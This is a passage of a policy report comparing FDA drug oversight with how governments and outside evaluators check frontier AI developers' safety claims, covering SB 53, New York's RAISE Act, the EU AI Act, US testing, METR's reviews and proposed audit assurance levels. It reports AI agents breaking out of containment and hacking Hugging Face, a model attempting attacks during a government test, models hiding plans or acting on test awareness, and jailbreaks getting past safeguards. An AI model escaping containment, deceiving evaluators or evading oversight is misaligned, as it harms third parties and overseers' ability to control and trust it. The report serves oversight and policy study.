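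Inspectors had cited researchers for false information in 22 of the 57 trials, for breaking the protocol in 42 and for poor records in 35. Thirty trials had failures to protect patients, or problems with consent or ethical oversight. The 57 trials led to 78 articles, three of which mentioned the problems. For 59 of the articles, the inspection had finished at least six months before publication, which left time to mention them. Seife found no later corrections or retractions that acknowledged the violations.

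In RECORD 4, a trial of another blood thinner, rivaroxaban, inspectors gave the worst grade to 8 of the 16 sites they visited. They found discarded medical records, falsification and other problems, and the FDA judged the entire study unreliable. The article reporting the trial's results mentions none of this. In a chemotherapy trial, a researcher falsified laboratory results to hide a patient's poor kidney and liver function, and the first dose killed the patient. The researcher went to prison, but the articles from that trial do not mention the fraud or the cause of the death.

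These numbers don't measure how common misconduct is, because Seife started from the worst inspections and could identify only a minority of the trials. Some authors may also have dropped the bad data without saying so. But the numbers are good evidence that a regulator can find fraud and protect its own decision from it, yet leave everyone else relying on the fraudulent results. The FDA withheld the names of affected trials because it regarded them as confidential commercial information.

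Inspectors also miss problems. A large trial can have a thousand sites. If one of them fabricates data and inspectors visit 16 at random, they have a 1.6 per cent chance of picking that site. The FDA improves those odds by choosing sites that enrolled many patients or reported odd results, but a careful fraudster at an average site could still go undetected.

Ranbaxy, an Indian maker of generic drugs, shows how long fraud can last. A former employee warned the FDA in 2005 that the company was inventing test data. It took until 2013 for Ranbaxy's US subsidiary to plead guilty to felony charges, including making false statements to the agency, and for the company to pay $500 million. By then Americans had been taking its products for years. The FDA had the power to inspect Ranbaxy but needed an insider to tell it what to look for.

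### Who pays for the review

Checking at this depth is expensive, and drug companies pay for most of it. FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025* puts income from prescription drug fees at $1.458 billion for the year to September 2025. Fees covered 77 per cent of the $1.76 billion the agency spent reviewing these drugs, and the programme employed the equivalent of 5,153 full-time staff. The programme's budget is about 175 times that of the Commerce Department's AI testing centre.

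In fiscal 2026 a company paid $4,682,003 to submit a drug application with clinical data, according to PolicyRisk's *FDA's Annual Prescription Drug Fees Rise to Fund Reviews and Staffing*. The fee was due on submission, whatever the FDA later decided. About 80 per cent of the planned fee income comes from annual charges on drugs already approved. A formula in the law sets the total before the year begins, so approving another drug mostly spreads the same total over more products rather than bringing the agency more money.

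The industry has influence because it helps set the terms attached to its fees, including how fast the FDA must review its products. Congress introduced the fees in 1992, and in return the FDA committed to deadlines. Every five years the agency and the industry negotiate new performance goals, and other groups can comment. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Human Medical Product User Fee Programs*, the government must send the next set of agreements to Congress by 15 January 2027.

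Most of these goals require the FDA to act on 90 per cent of submissions on time, and it met all ten of its review goals for submissions from fiscal 2024. Faster decisions help patients who are waiting for a good drug, but reviewers facing a deadline may approve drugs they would otherwise have examined for longer.

Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn tested this in 2008. They compared drugs approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times, and counted later safety problems such as withdrawals and new black-box warnings, the most serious kind on a US label. The rate was 14 per cent for drugs approved close to the deadline and 3 per cent for the rest. The FDA disputed the data. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five black-box warnings, but said the FDA had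 missed many too. In the revised analysis, the rate for the other drugs rose to 5 per cent, and the link with deadlines remained.

Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) returned to the question with a richer data set and found that decisions clustered just before deadlines, and again that those approvals had more safety problems. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, objected that this analysis left out obvious confounding variables and that its data contained several clear errors. The confounding objection is serious because a difficult application is more likely to take until the deadline, and a drug that was difficult to assess may be more likely to cause trouble later, even if nobody rushed.

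Evidence from the timing of approvals is less open to this objection. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that approvals around the world surge in December, at the ends of months and before national holidays. About 20 per cent come in December, compared with 8 per cent if they were spread evenly over the year. Drugs approved in these surges had more adverse effects, including deaths, and the association was strongest for the drugs that regulators had rushed most. Companies have some control over when they apply, so the timing isn't random, but there is no obvious reason why riskier drugs would come up for decision just before a holiday. Time pressure probably makes reviews worse, though the size of the effect is still in dispute.

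### The powers that do the work

The agreed protocols let the FDA's reviewers see that antidepressant trials had failed. The raw data let them test the claim about apixaban's effect on mortality, and inspections showed them which site to doubt. Companies put up with all three because the FDA can refuse to approve their drugs.

Companies that make food additives can avoid that refusal. The FDA also reviews petitions for new additives, but a company can instead declare an ingredient "generally recognized as safe" and sell it without telling the agency. In fiscal 2024 the FDA received 12 petitions for food and color additives, and 73 voluntary notices from companies that had made their own safety finding. The true number of substances sold based on a manufacturer's own judgement is unknown, but Ulrich and Lurie cite an estimate of about 1,000 by 2010.

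The FDA also has less leverage over duties that companies can neglect without delaying a sale. US law requires companies and researchers to post the results of many trials in the public registry, generally within a year of finishing data collection on the main outcome. In fiscal 2022, results were reported late for 41 per cent of the trials covered by the rule. The FDA sent only 57 warning letters about missing results between 2013 and April 2021, although 90 per cent of recipients responded by supplying the results, typically within three weeks.

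## How governments check AI developers' assessments

Before the FDA approved the drug apixaban, it obtained data on individual patients, sent inspectors to trial sites and made the companies wait until they had answered its questions. No government examines frontier AI models that thoroughly. California collects documents about the models, the EU can also demand access to them, and the US and UK governments test some models when developers agree.

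### What each tool can reveal

Take again the developer that claims its safeguards block 99 per cent of requests for help with a pathogen. If the law requires only documents, officials receive the claim and whatever summary the company wrote to support it. If they can also ask questions, they can find out how many requests the company tried, in which languages, and who wrote them. They may still not think to ask whether the company ran a harder test, did badly and left it out. An employee could tell them, and is more likely to if the law protects the employee's job.

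With a right of access, officials can examine the logs or send the model their own requests. To get useful results of its own, a government also needs computing power and people who can design good tests, such as biologists and security experts. Officials get the most direct view when they are placed inside the company, where they can watch tests as they happen, including those the company abandons. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at nuclear power plants and moves them after some years so that they don't grow too close to the staff. None of the AI regimes below does anything similar. The closest arrangement is the near-employee access that Anthropic voluntarily gave METR, without government involvement.

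| Regime | What the developer submits | Who reads it | What officials can demand next | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Public framework and model reports, confidential summaries of internal risks, incident reports | Office of Emergency Services, Attorney General | Nothing further under the act itself | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Much the same, plus a statement of who owns the company | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Extra reports, if the office makes a rule requiring them | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
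| EU AI Act | Notification of the most advanced models, incident reports and, under a voluntary code, full model reports | EU AI Office | Documents, answers, access to the model and its source code, corrective measures | €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| US Executive Order 14409 | The model itself, if the developer takes part | National security agencies | Nothing, because participation is voluntary | None |

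### California's published promises

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, with the heaviest duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a frontier framework that describes, among other things, how they decide whether a model is dangerous, how they use outside assessors and how they manage the risks of models they use internally. The law lets each developer decide most of its framework's content but requires the developer to follow it. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

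When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and state how much third-party evaluators were involved. It could lawfully report no third-party involvement unless its own framework had promised some.

Some information goes only to the state. Large developers send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, developers must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

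The office must review the incident reports, but the act gives it no power to demand more documents, inspect a company or test a model. Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must keep the unredacted text for five years, but the act does not entitle any official to read it. The Attorney General could probably obtain it in a lawsuit, but would first need a reason to sue.

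In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation mainly objects that California has no systematic way to check compliance and will depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's own suspicions. An earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General write rules. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* (2025), the legislature replaced that power with a requirement that the Department of Technology recommend changes.

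It is hard for outsiders to check even which developers the law covers, because a developer knows far better than anyone else how much computing power it used. A company that reaches the same capabilities with fewer operations can also stay below the law's computing threshold. The department must make its first recommendations by 1 January 2027, and legislators told it to consider whether outsiders can verify the definitions.

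Defenders of SB 53 see its light requirements as a strength. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey, argues that mandatory transparency is the right way to start when a technology changes faster than detailed rules can. A stricter bill may also have had no realistic chance of becoming law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills with foreign rules, found that the most demanding state proposals had failed, while modest ones close to existing industry practice had become law.

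*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, takes its title from the approach that Bommasani and colleagues recommended to California. It presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy. In its account, companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies have the power to verify their claims. The statute fits the description of what companies do much better than the description of government verification. The report itself says California will need a stronger system of evaluation and better information about serious incidents.

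Making promises enforceable also gives developers a reason to keep them vague. A developer that commits to testing every model for 30 days with three outside teams can break the law by using only two, but it is much harder to show that a developer has broken a commitment to "appropriate testing". The act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but a vague promise isn't false, and it exempts honest mistakes that were reasonable.

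### An incident that California did not have to hear about

In 2026 OpenAI agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), the state said the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold.

The act recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. The first two are theft of or tampering with a model's weights, and loss of control of a model, but these count only if they result in a death or an injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases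 catastrophic risk, even if no harm results. An AI system can therefore break into another company without triggering a report, so long as nobody is hurt, the damage is no more than $1 billion and the system did not deceive its own developer.

This is a serious weakness in a law meant to produce early evidence. Near misses are much more common than disasters, and officials could learn from them before anyone dies. Scott Wiener, the state senator who introduced both SB 53 and the broader bill the governor vetoed, called the narrower approach a mistake.

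As of early December 2026, California does not appear to have fined or sued any developer under SB 53. That may mean companies are complying, but the state has few ways to find out if they aren't. The maximum penalty of $1 million is also small for these companies. For a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion, it is 0.005 per cent of revenue, while the EU's maximum of 3 per cent would be $600 million.

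### What employees can safely report

A frontier developer in California may not punish a "covered employee" for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues that the company is breaking the act or creating a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. If the employee shows that the report contributed to a punishment such as dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation.

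But the whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, attributes this narrow eligibility to late amendments. An engineer who notices that safeguards were switched off during a product launch, or a contractor who grades the model's answers, might not qualify.

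California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations. But they lack the special protection for reporting a danger that breaks no rule, and under SB 53 a company writes many of its own rules. The Ranbaxy case suggests that even a regulator with full inspection powers may need an insider's help. New York's act has no whistleblower section.

### New York's new office

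The governor signed the amended RAISE Act in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies most of California's definitions and duties. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a lawyers' summary, describes the deadline for reporting incidents as a marked departure, at 72 hours instead of 15 days. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has happened, or earlier if it learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, so it can't gain time by delaying its determination.

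The bigger difference is that New York is setting up an office for this law inside its Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. Large developers must file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, renew it every two years and name their major owners. The office registers developers without judging or approving their models. The fine for not filing is $1,000 a day, plus whatever the company owes towards the office's costs.

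New York's office can also make rules, which California's emergency office mostly cannot. The two states define an incident the same way, so the Hugging Face hack would probably not have counted in New York either. But New York's office could require additional reports without new legislation. It is not clear that it could send in inspectors or insist on testing a model. Illinois has instead added mandatory independent audits, as MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes.

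### The EU's right to look inside

The EU AI Act gives officials much deeper access. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which the law presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of these models must notify the European Commission, evaluate and secure the models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

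Most of the companies concerned follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act, but has to show that it complies in some other way.

Under the code's safety chapter, a signatory gives the AI Office a model report by the time it puts a new model on the market. The report describes the model, the tests and the safeguards, and explains why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable. This explanation is close to the four-step argument a checker needs, and the office receives more of the report than the public does.

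Signatories must also have qualified independent evaluators test the model, with two exceptions. They can skip this step if the model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already gone through the process, or if they looked for a suitable evaluator early enough and found none. The second exception is reasonable while good evaluators are scarce, but it makes the requirement depend on how many evaluators are available.

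The code sets its own deadlines for reporting incidents: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm to people, property or the environment. A hack like the one on Hugging Face would be more likely to require a report under this list than under California's, because this list covers serious breaches even if nobody is hurt.

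If the AI Office doubts what it receives, three articles of the Act set out what can follow:

- **Article 91** lets the Commission demand a developer's documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company first, and a scientific panel of independent experts can ask the Commission to send a request, according to the text in RGPD's *Power to request documentation and information*.
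- **Article 92** lets the AI Office evaluate the model if that information is insufficient, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations* shows that it must consult a board of member states first and that the Commission can appoint independent experts to do the work. Evaluators can get access through an API or other technical means, and this can include source code, according to the European Commission's *Article 92*.
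- **Article 93** lets the Commission require a developer to comply with the Act or reduce a serious systemic risk. It can also make the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

To check compliance, officials must start with the documents and can test the model only if the documents don't show whether the developer has complied. They can test it without reviewing documents first when they are investigating a systemic risk, for example after a warning from the scientific panel.

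Developers' obligations began in August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate, order corrections or impose fines until 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the same date and the maximum fine. During the first year, the AI Office collected information and held "technical compliance dialogues" with companies. The Commission calls these dialogues its first tool of choice and said that one important thing would not change in August 2026.

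No fine or formal order against a frontier developer appears to have followed by early December, though four months is a short time for a regulator to build a case. Engineers may explain a weakness more openly in informal talks than in response to a legal demand. But outsiders cannot tell whether the office asked hard questions or accepted the first answer. The FDA also negotiates in private, but it then makes a public decision.

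### Classified tests in the United States

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, set up a voluntary system for testing models' hacking abilities. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a small group of national security officials builds classified benchmarks and sets a threshold. If a model meets the threshold, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) designates it a "covered frontier model". The government then asks the developer for access to the model for up to 30 days before its first release to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

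Thirty days is a useful amount of time compared with the ten business days METR had for Mythos 5.1, and the agencies can use secret knowledge of real attacks. But the benchmarks cover only cyber capabilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but very good at helping people make pathogens would not meet the threshold.

Keeping a hacking test secret helps stop developers from training their models on the questions and attackers from learning which weaknesses worry the government. But the Federation objects that the director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert able to catch mistakes. If the threshold were too high, or officials applied it more strictly to one company than to another, nobody else could tell. The order also has no public criteria for choosing trusted partners, although early access to a powerful model is commercially valuable.

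The Federation proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as assessors. These centres have secure buildings and cleared staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI companies for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The proposal would cause some delay, and it solves only part of the problem, because the centres are independent of the developers but not of the government. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, is a major sponsor, and the NSA itself sponsors the Center for Communications and Computing at the Institute for Defense Analyses, one of the four centres the Federation names.

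On 12 June, ten days after the order, the government acted against a model without any such test. It issued an export control directive that effectively suspended access to Anthropic's Fable 5 worldwide. According to *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way (Sexton, 2026), another company had found a jailbreak and alerted officials who had played no part in earlier safety evaluations. The government later lifted the restrictions without explaining what had changed. It took no comparable action against OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which Sexton considers similarly capable.

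Officials may have had good reasons that they could not publish. But developers can't learn from that episode what they must do to keep a model on the market, and the public can't tell whether Fable 5 became safer.

### What the American and British testers do

In September 2025 CAISI, a US government centre, compared three models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, with four American ones. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. The centre did not need DeepSeek's cooperation because the company publishes its models' weights. It does need the cooperation of American companies to test their closed models, and those companies can end their voluntary agreements with the centre.

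The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, used the DeepSeek results to argue that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The results may be sound, but outsiders would trust them more if the centre also published its findings on American models.

The UK AI Security Institute has produced more results, including a detailed investigation of the attacks Mythos 5 attempted during one of the institute's security tests. A developer's summary might have described the incident in a single sentence. The incident also shows that government testing can create its own risks, and that government testers need containment as good as a developer's.

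The institute's access to models is no more guaranteed than CAISSI's, though. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without the institute's tests, then gave the institute early access to Mythos 5.2. Even with better funding, the institute can't test a model that the company doesn't provide.

### Money, staff and political control

Sexton puts CAISI's budget at $15 million a year, while ABC News reported $10 million. At an assumed cost of $250,000 per specialist, $10 million would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. Sexton and the America First Policy Institute, a group close to the Trump administration, both want Congress to provide at least $100 million a year. OpenAI has also asked for more money for the centre.

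New York has more dependable funding, because large developers must cover its office's costs in proportion to their shares. This resembles the FDA's user fees, but the act doesn't require New York to negotiate performance goals with the companies that pay. In California, the emergency office needs people who can tell a serious risk summary from an empty one. It has recruited at least one person who helped write the Carnegie report. Another has gone to Anthropic, and one of the report's advisers has gone to OpenAI, which suggests that the office is competing with developers for people who know both the law and the technology.

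In April 2026 the administration hired a director for CAISSI and dismissed them within days. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of its parent institute has run the centre since. By August, members of Congress were asking why the centre had stopped publishing reports on the safety of particular systems.

The White House has meanwhile become more involved in the centre's work. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move there and report to Michael Kratsios, head of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Lutnick had reportedly invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre about six months earlier.

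In November, the Associated Press reported that critics of the centre's informal reporting line to the White House worried, among other things, that officials could alter or mute findings in deference to the technology industry. Others thought the connection might bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could happen, because companies would find it harder to ignore a tester that has the president's attention, but the president's staff could also overrule it more easily. There is no public evidence that the White House has changed a particular result, but the centre's findings on individual models are unpublished, so outsiders would be unlikely to notice if it did.

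A law could protect the centre better, for instance by giving its director a fixed term and requiring it to publish at least a summary of each evaluation. Those measures would not guarantee good work, but they would make interference easier to see. For now, the administration relies heavily on the companies. In September, Trump asked them for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, and by early November the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance.

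## What outside evaluators can see and how sure they can be

Governments test few models themselves, so outside evaluators such as METR do much of the checking, and they can check only what a developer lets them see. Brundage and colleagues report that in December 2025 most evaluators had the same access as ordinary users. A few got earlier or greater access than the public, usually under one-off confidential contracts.

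### What each kind of access reveals

Evaluators with *black-box* access can only send requests to a model and read its answers. Those with *white-box* access can also inspect and change its weights, and *grey-box* access is in between. Developers can share more than the model itself.

| Access | A claim the evaluator can check | A claim that needs other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | The product refuses these 200 requests about pathogens | The model knows too little to help with them |
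| Model without safeguards | The model knows too little to help, even when it tries | The public version refuses |
| Internal reasoning | The model wrote nothing about being tested before it answered | The model did not suspect a test |
| Weights | A week of extra training does not bring out a hidden skill | The company stores the weights securely |
| Training records | The developer removed certain virology papers from the training data | The model can't work out what the papers contained |
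| Staff interviews | The safety team knew about a failed test before the release | Nobody ran a test that the interviewees never heard of |
| Compute records | The declared training runs account for all the chips' time | The models from those runs are safe |

An evaluator with only the public interface can't tell whether a model that refused a request could have done what was asked. Testing the model with its safeguards switched off shows whether it could, and also what an attacker could get by defeating them. The evaluator still needs to test the model with its safeguards on, to find out how hard they are to defeat.

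Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and evaluators who can read it sometimes find a plan that the model conceals in its answer. Finding no such plan is weaker evidence, because a model can act on a suspicion that it is being tested without writing it down. Evaluators with access to the weights can also examine the model's internal activity, which an ordinary API doesn't expose. Anthropic used this activity to estimate how often test awareness had influenced Mythos 5.2.

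Compute records can help auditors detect undisclosed models. If a developer has 100,000 chips and can account for the use of only 60,000, it could have used the rest to train a model that auditors don't know about. But this accounting is technically difficult, and Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to take most claims about computing power on trust except at the highest levels of assurance.

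### Four levels of assurance

Financial auditors promise much less than the guarantee against fraud that many people see in a clean audit. To prevent the same misunderstanding about AI audits, Brundage and colleagues propose that every audit state one of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), so that readers know how far the auditor relied on the company's word.

| Level | Time and estimated cost | What auditors examine | What they take on trust |
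|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | A few weeks to a few months, $300,000 to $600,000 | One system through an API, in several versions and with its filters on and off, plus a few internal documents and interviews | Most of what the company says about itself |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | Several months, $1 million or more | One or more systems with grey-box access, samples of logs, safety documents, compute records, and staff from several departments | That the samples are typical and the company is not actively deceiving them |
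| AAL-3 (high) | Several years, several million dollars a year | Everything the company does, with white-box access and continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous, several million dollars a year | The same, plus the hardware, with tamper-evident logs and unannounced inspections by several teams | That nobody has found a completely new way to cheat or an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography |

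The paper calls its cost estimates very uncertain, but even the higher ones are modest by the standards of drug regulation. The fee for one FDA drug application, about $4.7 million, would pay for four AAL-2 audits at the low end of the estimated range. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Its January 2026 forecast was that AAL-2 would be practical by the middle of that year if companies and auditors invested in protecting trade secrets and agreed on methods.

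The paper considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. An AAL-3 auditor would need cryptographic records of how the company trained each model, and software that detects changes in behaviour across all its systems. The auditor would also need authority to examine any decision and read internal messages about safety, which no frontier developer appears to have given an outsider. AAL-4 would require chips that can prove what they have been running, and auditors would destroy samples of the hardware to check for tampering. Much of this technology still needs research. The paper suggested AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if large investments began soon.

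Few chatbot buyers would ever need AAL-4. In the paper, it is meant for cases such as a safety agreement between the United States and China, where each side would assume the other might cheat.

### One claim at each level

Suppose a developer says, "Our safeguards block assistance with biological weapons."

At AAL-1, a small team that includes biologists might spend three weeks on the claim. It sends the model 200 requests and gets 120 dangerously useful answers with the filters off and two with them on. The team can report that the filters stopped 118 of the 120, which is much more informative than a count of refusals alone. But it has to trust the company's statement that every customer gets the same filters.

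At AAL-2, auditors would check that the model they tested matches the one customers use. They would rerun some of the company's test attacks on its filters and read the logs of others, which could reveal whether the company had published only its best results. They might also have discovered that Anthropic's biological filters did not cover its contractors' traffic, but only if their sample had included that traffic.

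An AAL-3 auditor would have that traffic in scope from the start and would get an alert if an engineer relaxed a filter. Auditors would not expect to catch a company secretly running an unfiltered copy for a favoured client on undeclared chips until AAL-4.

Even an AAL-4 audit could not prove that the safeguards will hold. Higher levels mainly reduce the chance that the company has misled the auditors, by mistake or on purpose. They help less with questions the company can't answer either, such as whether an untried kind of attack would get past the filters.

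The finding would also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors list the conditions each conclusion depends on, and that the conclusion lapse when any of them changes. Auditors might review a company's management once or twice a year and again after each major release or incident, while software monitors the settings that change daily. For the biological claim, a new version of the filter should be enough to trigger another test.

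### What evaluators have done so far

Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first AAL-1 audits. That report covers the risk that a model would covertly undermine its developer's work. Brundage and colleagues also mention an outside review of OpenAI's safety work for gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. Review before release is especially valuable for such a model because the developer can't recall the copies if someone finds a problem later. OpenAI and Anthropic have also assessed each other's systems. Each had the expertise to do this well but also had a commercial interest in how its rival looked.

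The closest follow-up to the sabotage review was much more thorough. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how a small METR team spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying whether AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. The team saw performance data for released and unreleased models, figures on computing power and staffing, and employee surveys, and it interviewed about 15 employees. It did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or to the unreleased models.

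METR also read the private version of Anthropic's August risk report, which differed from the public one. The public report said AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but wrote that a speed-up of more than two was plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement may have been true, but outsiders could not have known from it how close the estimate was to two.

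In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An evaluator can therefore accept a developer's overall conclusion and still doubt an important step in the argument.

Better access did not give METR a precise answer. Its main estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica notes that the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR was confident that growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, but only tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80 per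 cent of it.

In several respects this was close to AAL-2, though it covered one question and not the company's safety as a whole.

OpenAI started a similar programme in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations whose staff will work inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its people will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them. The team will look at training, evaluations and internal use, and at whether anyone could detect such reasoning. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a narrower, six-week review of how well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

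In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to give outside evaluators the access that employees have. Apollo's team will instead work under "scoped rules of access", and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of the promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees but praises the choice of partners and points out that nobody was forcing OpenAI to do any of this. Both points are fair. Six people with four months can find out a lot about one question, but much less if the company has to approve each new place they want to look.

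The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists three uses for outside assessments: confirming a developer's claims, adding independent methods and supplementing the developer's expertise. An assessment may not do all three. METR's comparison of the two risk reports helped test a claim by Anthropic. Apollo's pilot is mainly a new investigation, and it could be excellent without confirming anything in OpenAI's latest system card.

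### Protecting secrets during an audit

Deep access can expose a model's weights, its training methods and details that developers leave out of their public reports. But companies already share secrets with financial auditors, potential buyers and the testers they hire to break into their networks, so confidentiality is a poor reason to refuse access altogether.

Brundage and colleagues describe several ways to protect a developer's confidential information. Evaluators can work in the developer's offices, on computers that the developer secures and monitors. They also describe the *clean teams* used in mergers, whose members see confidential data but take no part in decisions where it could create a conflict of interest. Auditors can also divide the work so that nobody sees everything.

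A more technical option is a *secure enclave*, a protected area of a chip. The developer's model runs the evaluator's test inside it, so the evaluator can't copy the model and the developer can't read the questions. The UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have tried this on Nvidia H100 chips with OpenMined's PySyft framework, but only with small systems that aren't in commercial use. Frontier models are much harder to test this way because they run on many chips at once.

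These protections can also conflict. Brundage and colleagues say that developers should not be able to observe or influence an auditor's tests, since they could then train the next model to pass them. But a company that monitors the auditor's laptop may see every test question. Locking down computers also doesn't stop people from remembering what they saw. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, which lets it compare their practices but could make each company worry about what the other might learn. Export controls and privacy law may also keep some evaluators from seeing certain material.

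Evaluators with secure access may still be unable to publish what they see. METR's October study was heavily redacted, but it included a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss, so readers can at least see where they are relying on METR's judgement. Apollo has secured the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work at OpenAI. Brundage and colleagues would go further and send the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. Under their proposal, auditors would draw an unfavourable conclusion if a company refused access without a good reason, as financial auditors may.

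OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A delay is sensible for a flaw that criminals could use the same day, but a delay with no fixed end could leave customers using the model for months before they learn of a weakness.

### Which tests governments should run themselves

Some information may be too sensitive to share with any private evaluator. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) examines who carries out audits in nine high-risk settings, including aircraft certification, cybersecurity at nuclear plants, company accounts and medical software. It divides each audit into three steps, which are designing the audit, collecting the evidence and judging it. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three. For the security of radio devices,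 private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies supervise the auditors.

From these cases the paper derives a three-step method for AI:

1. Ask how critical the audit is. Public bodies should be more involved if the possible harm to outsiders is severe, the risk is uncertain, the information is sensitive or a developer's claims are expensive to verify.
2. Ask who already has the staff, skills and access to do the work efficiently, or could acquire them. This matters more when the audit is less critical.
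3. Assign each part of the audit to a suitable body, which can mean that public and private auditors share one job.

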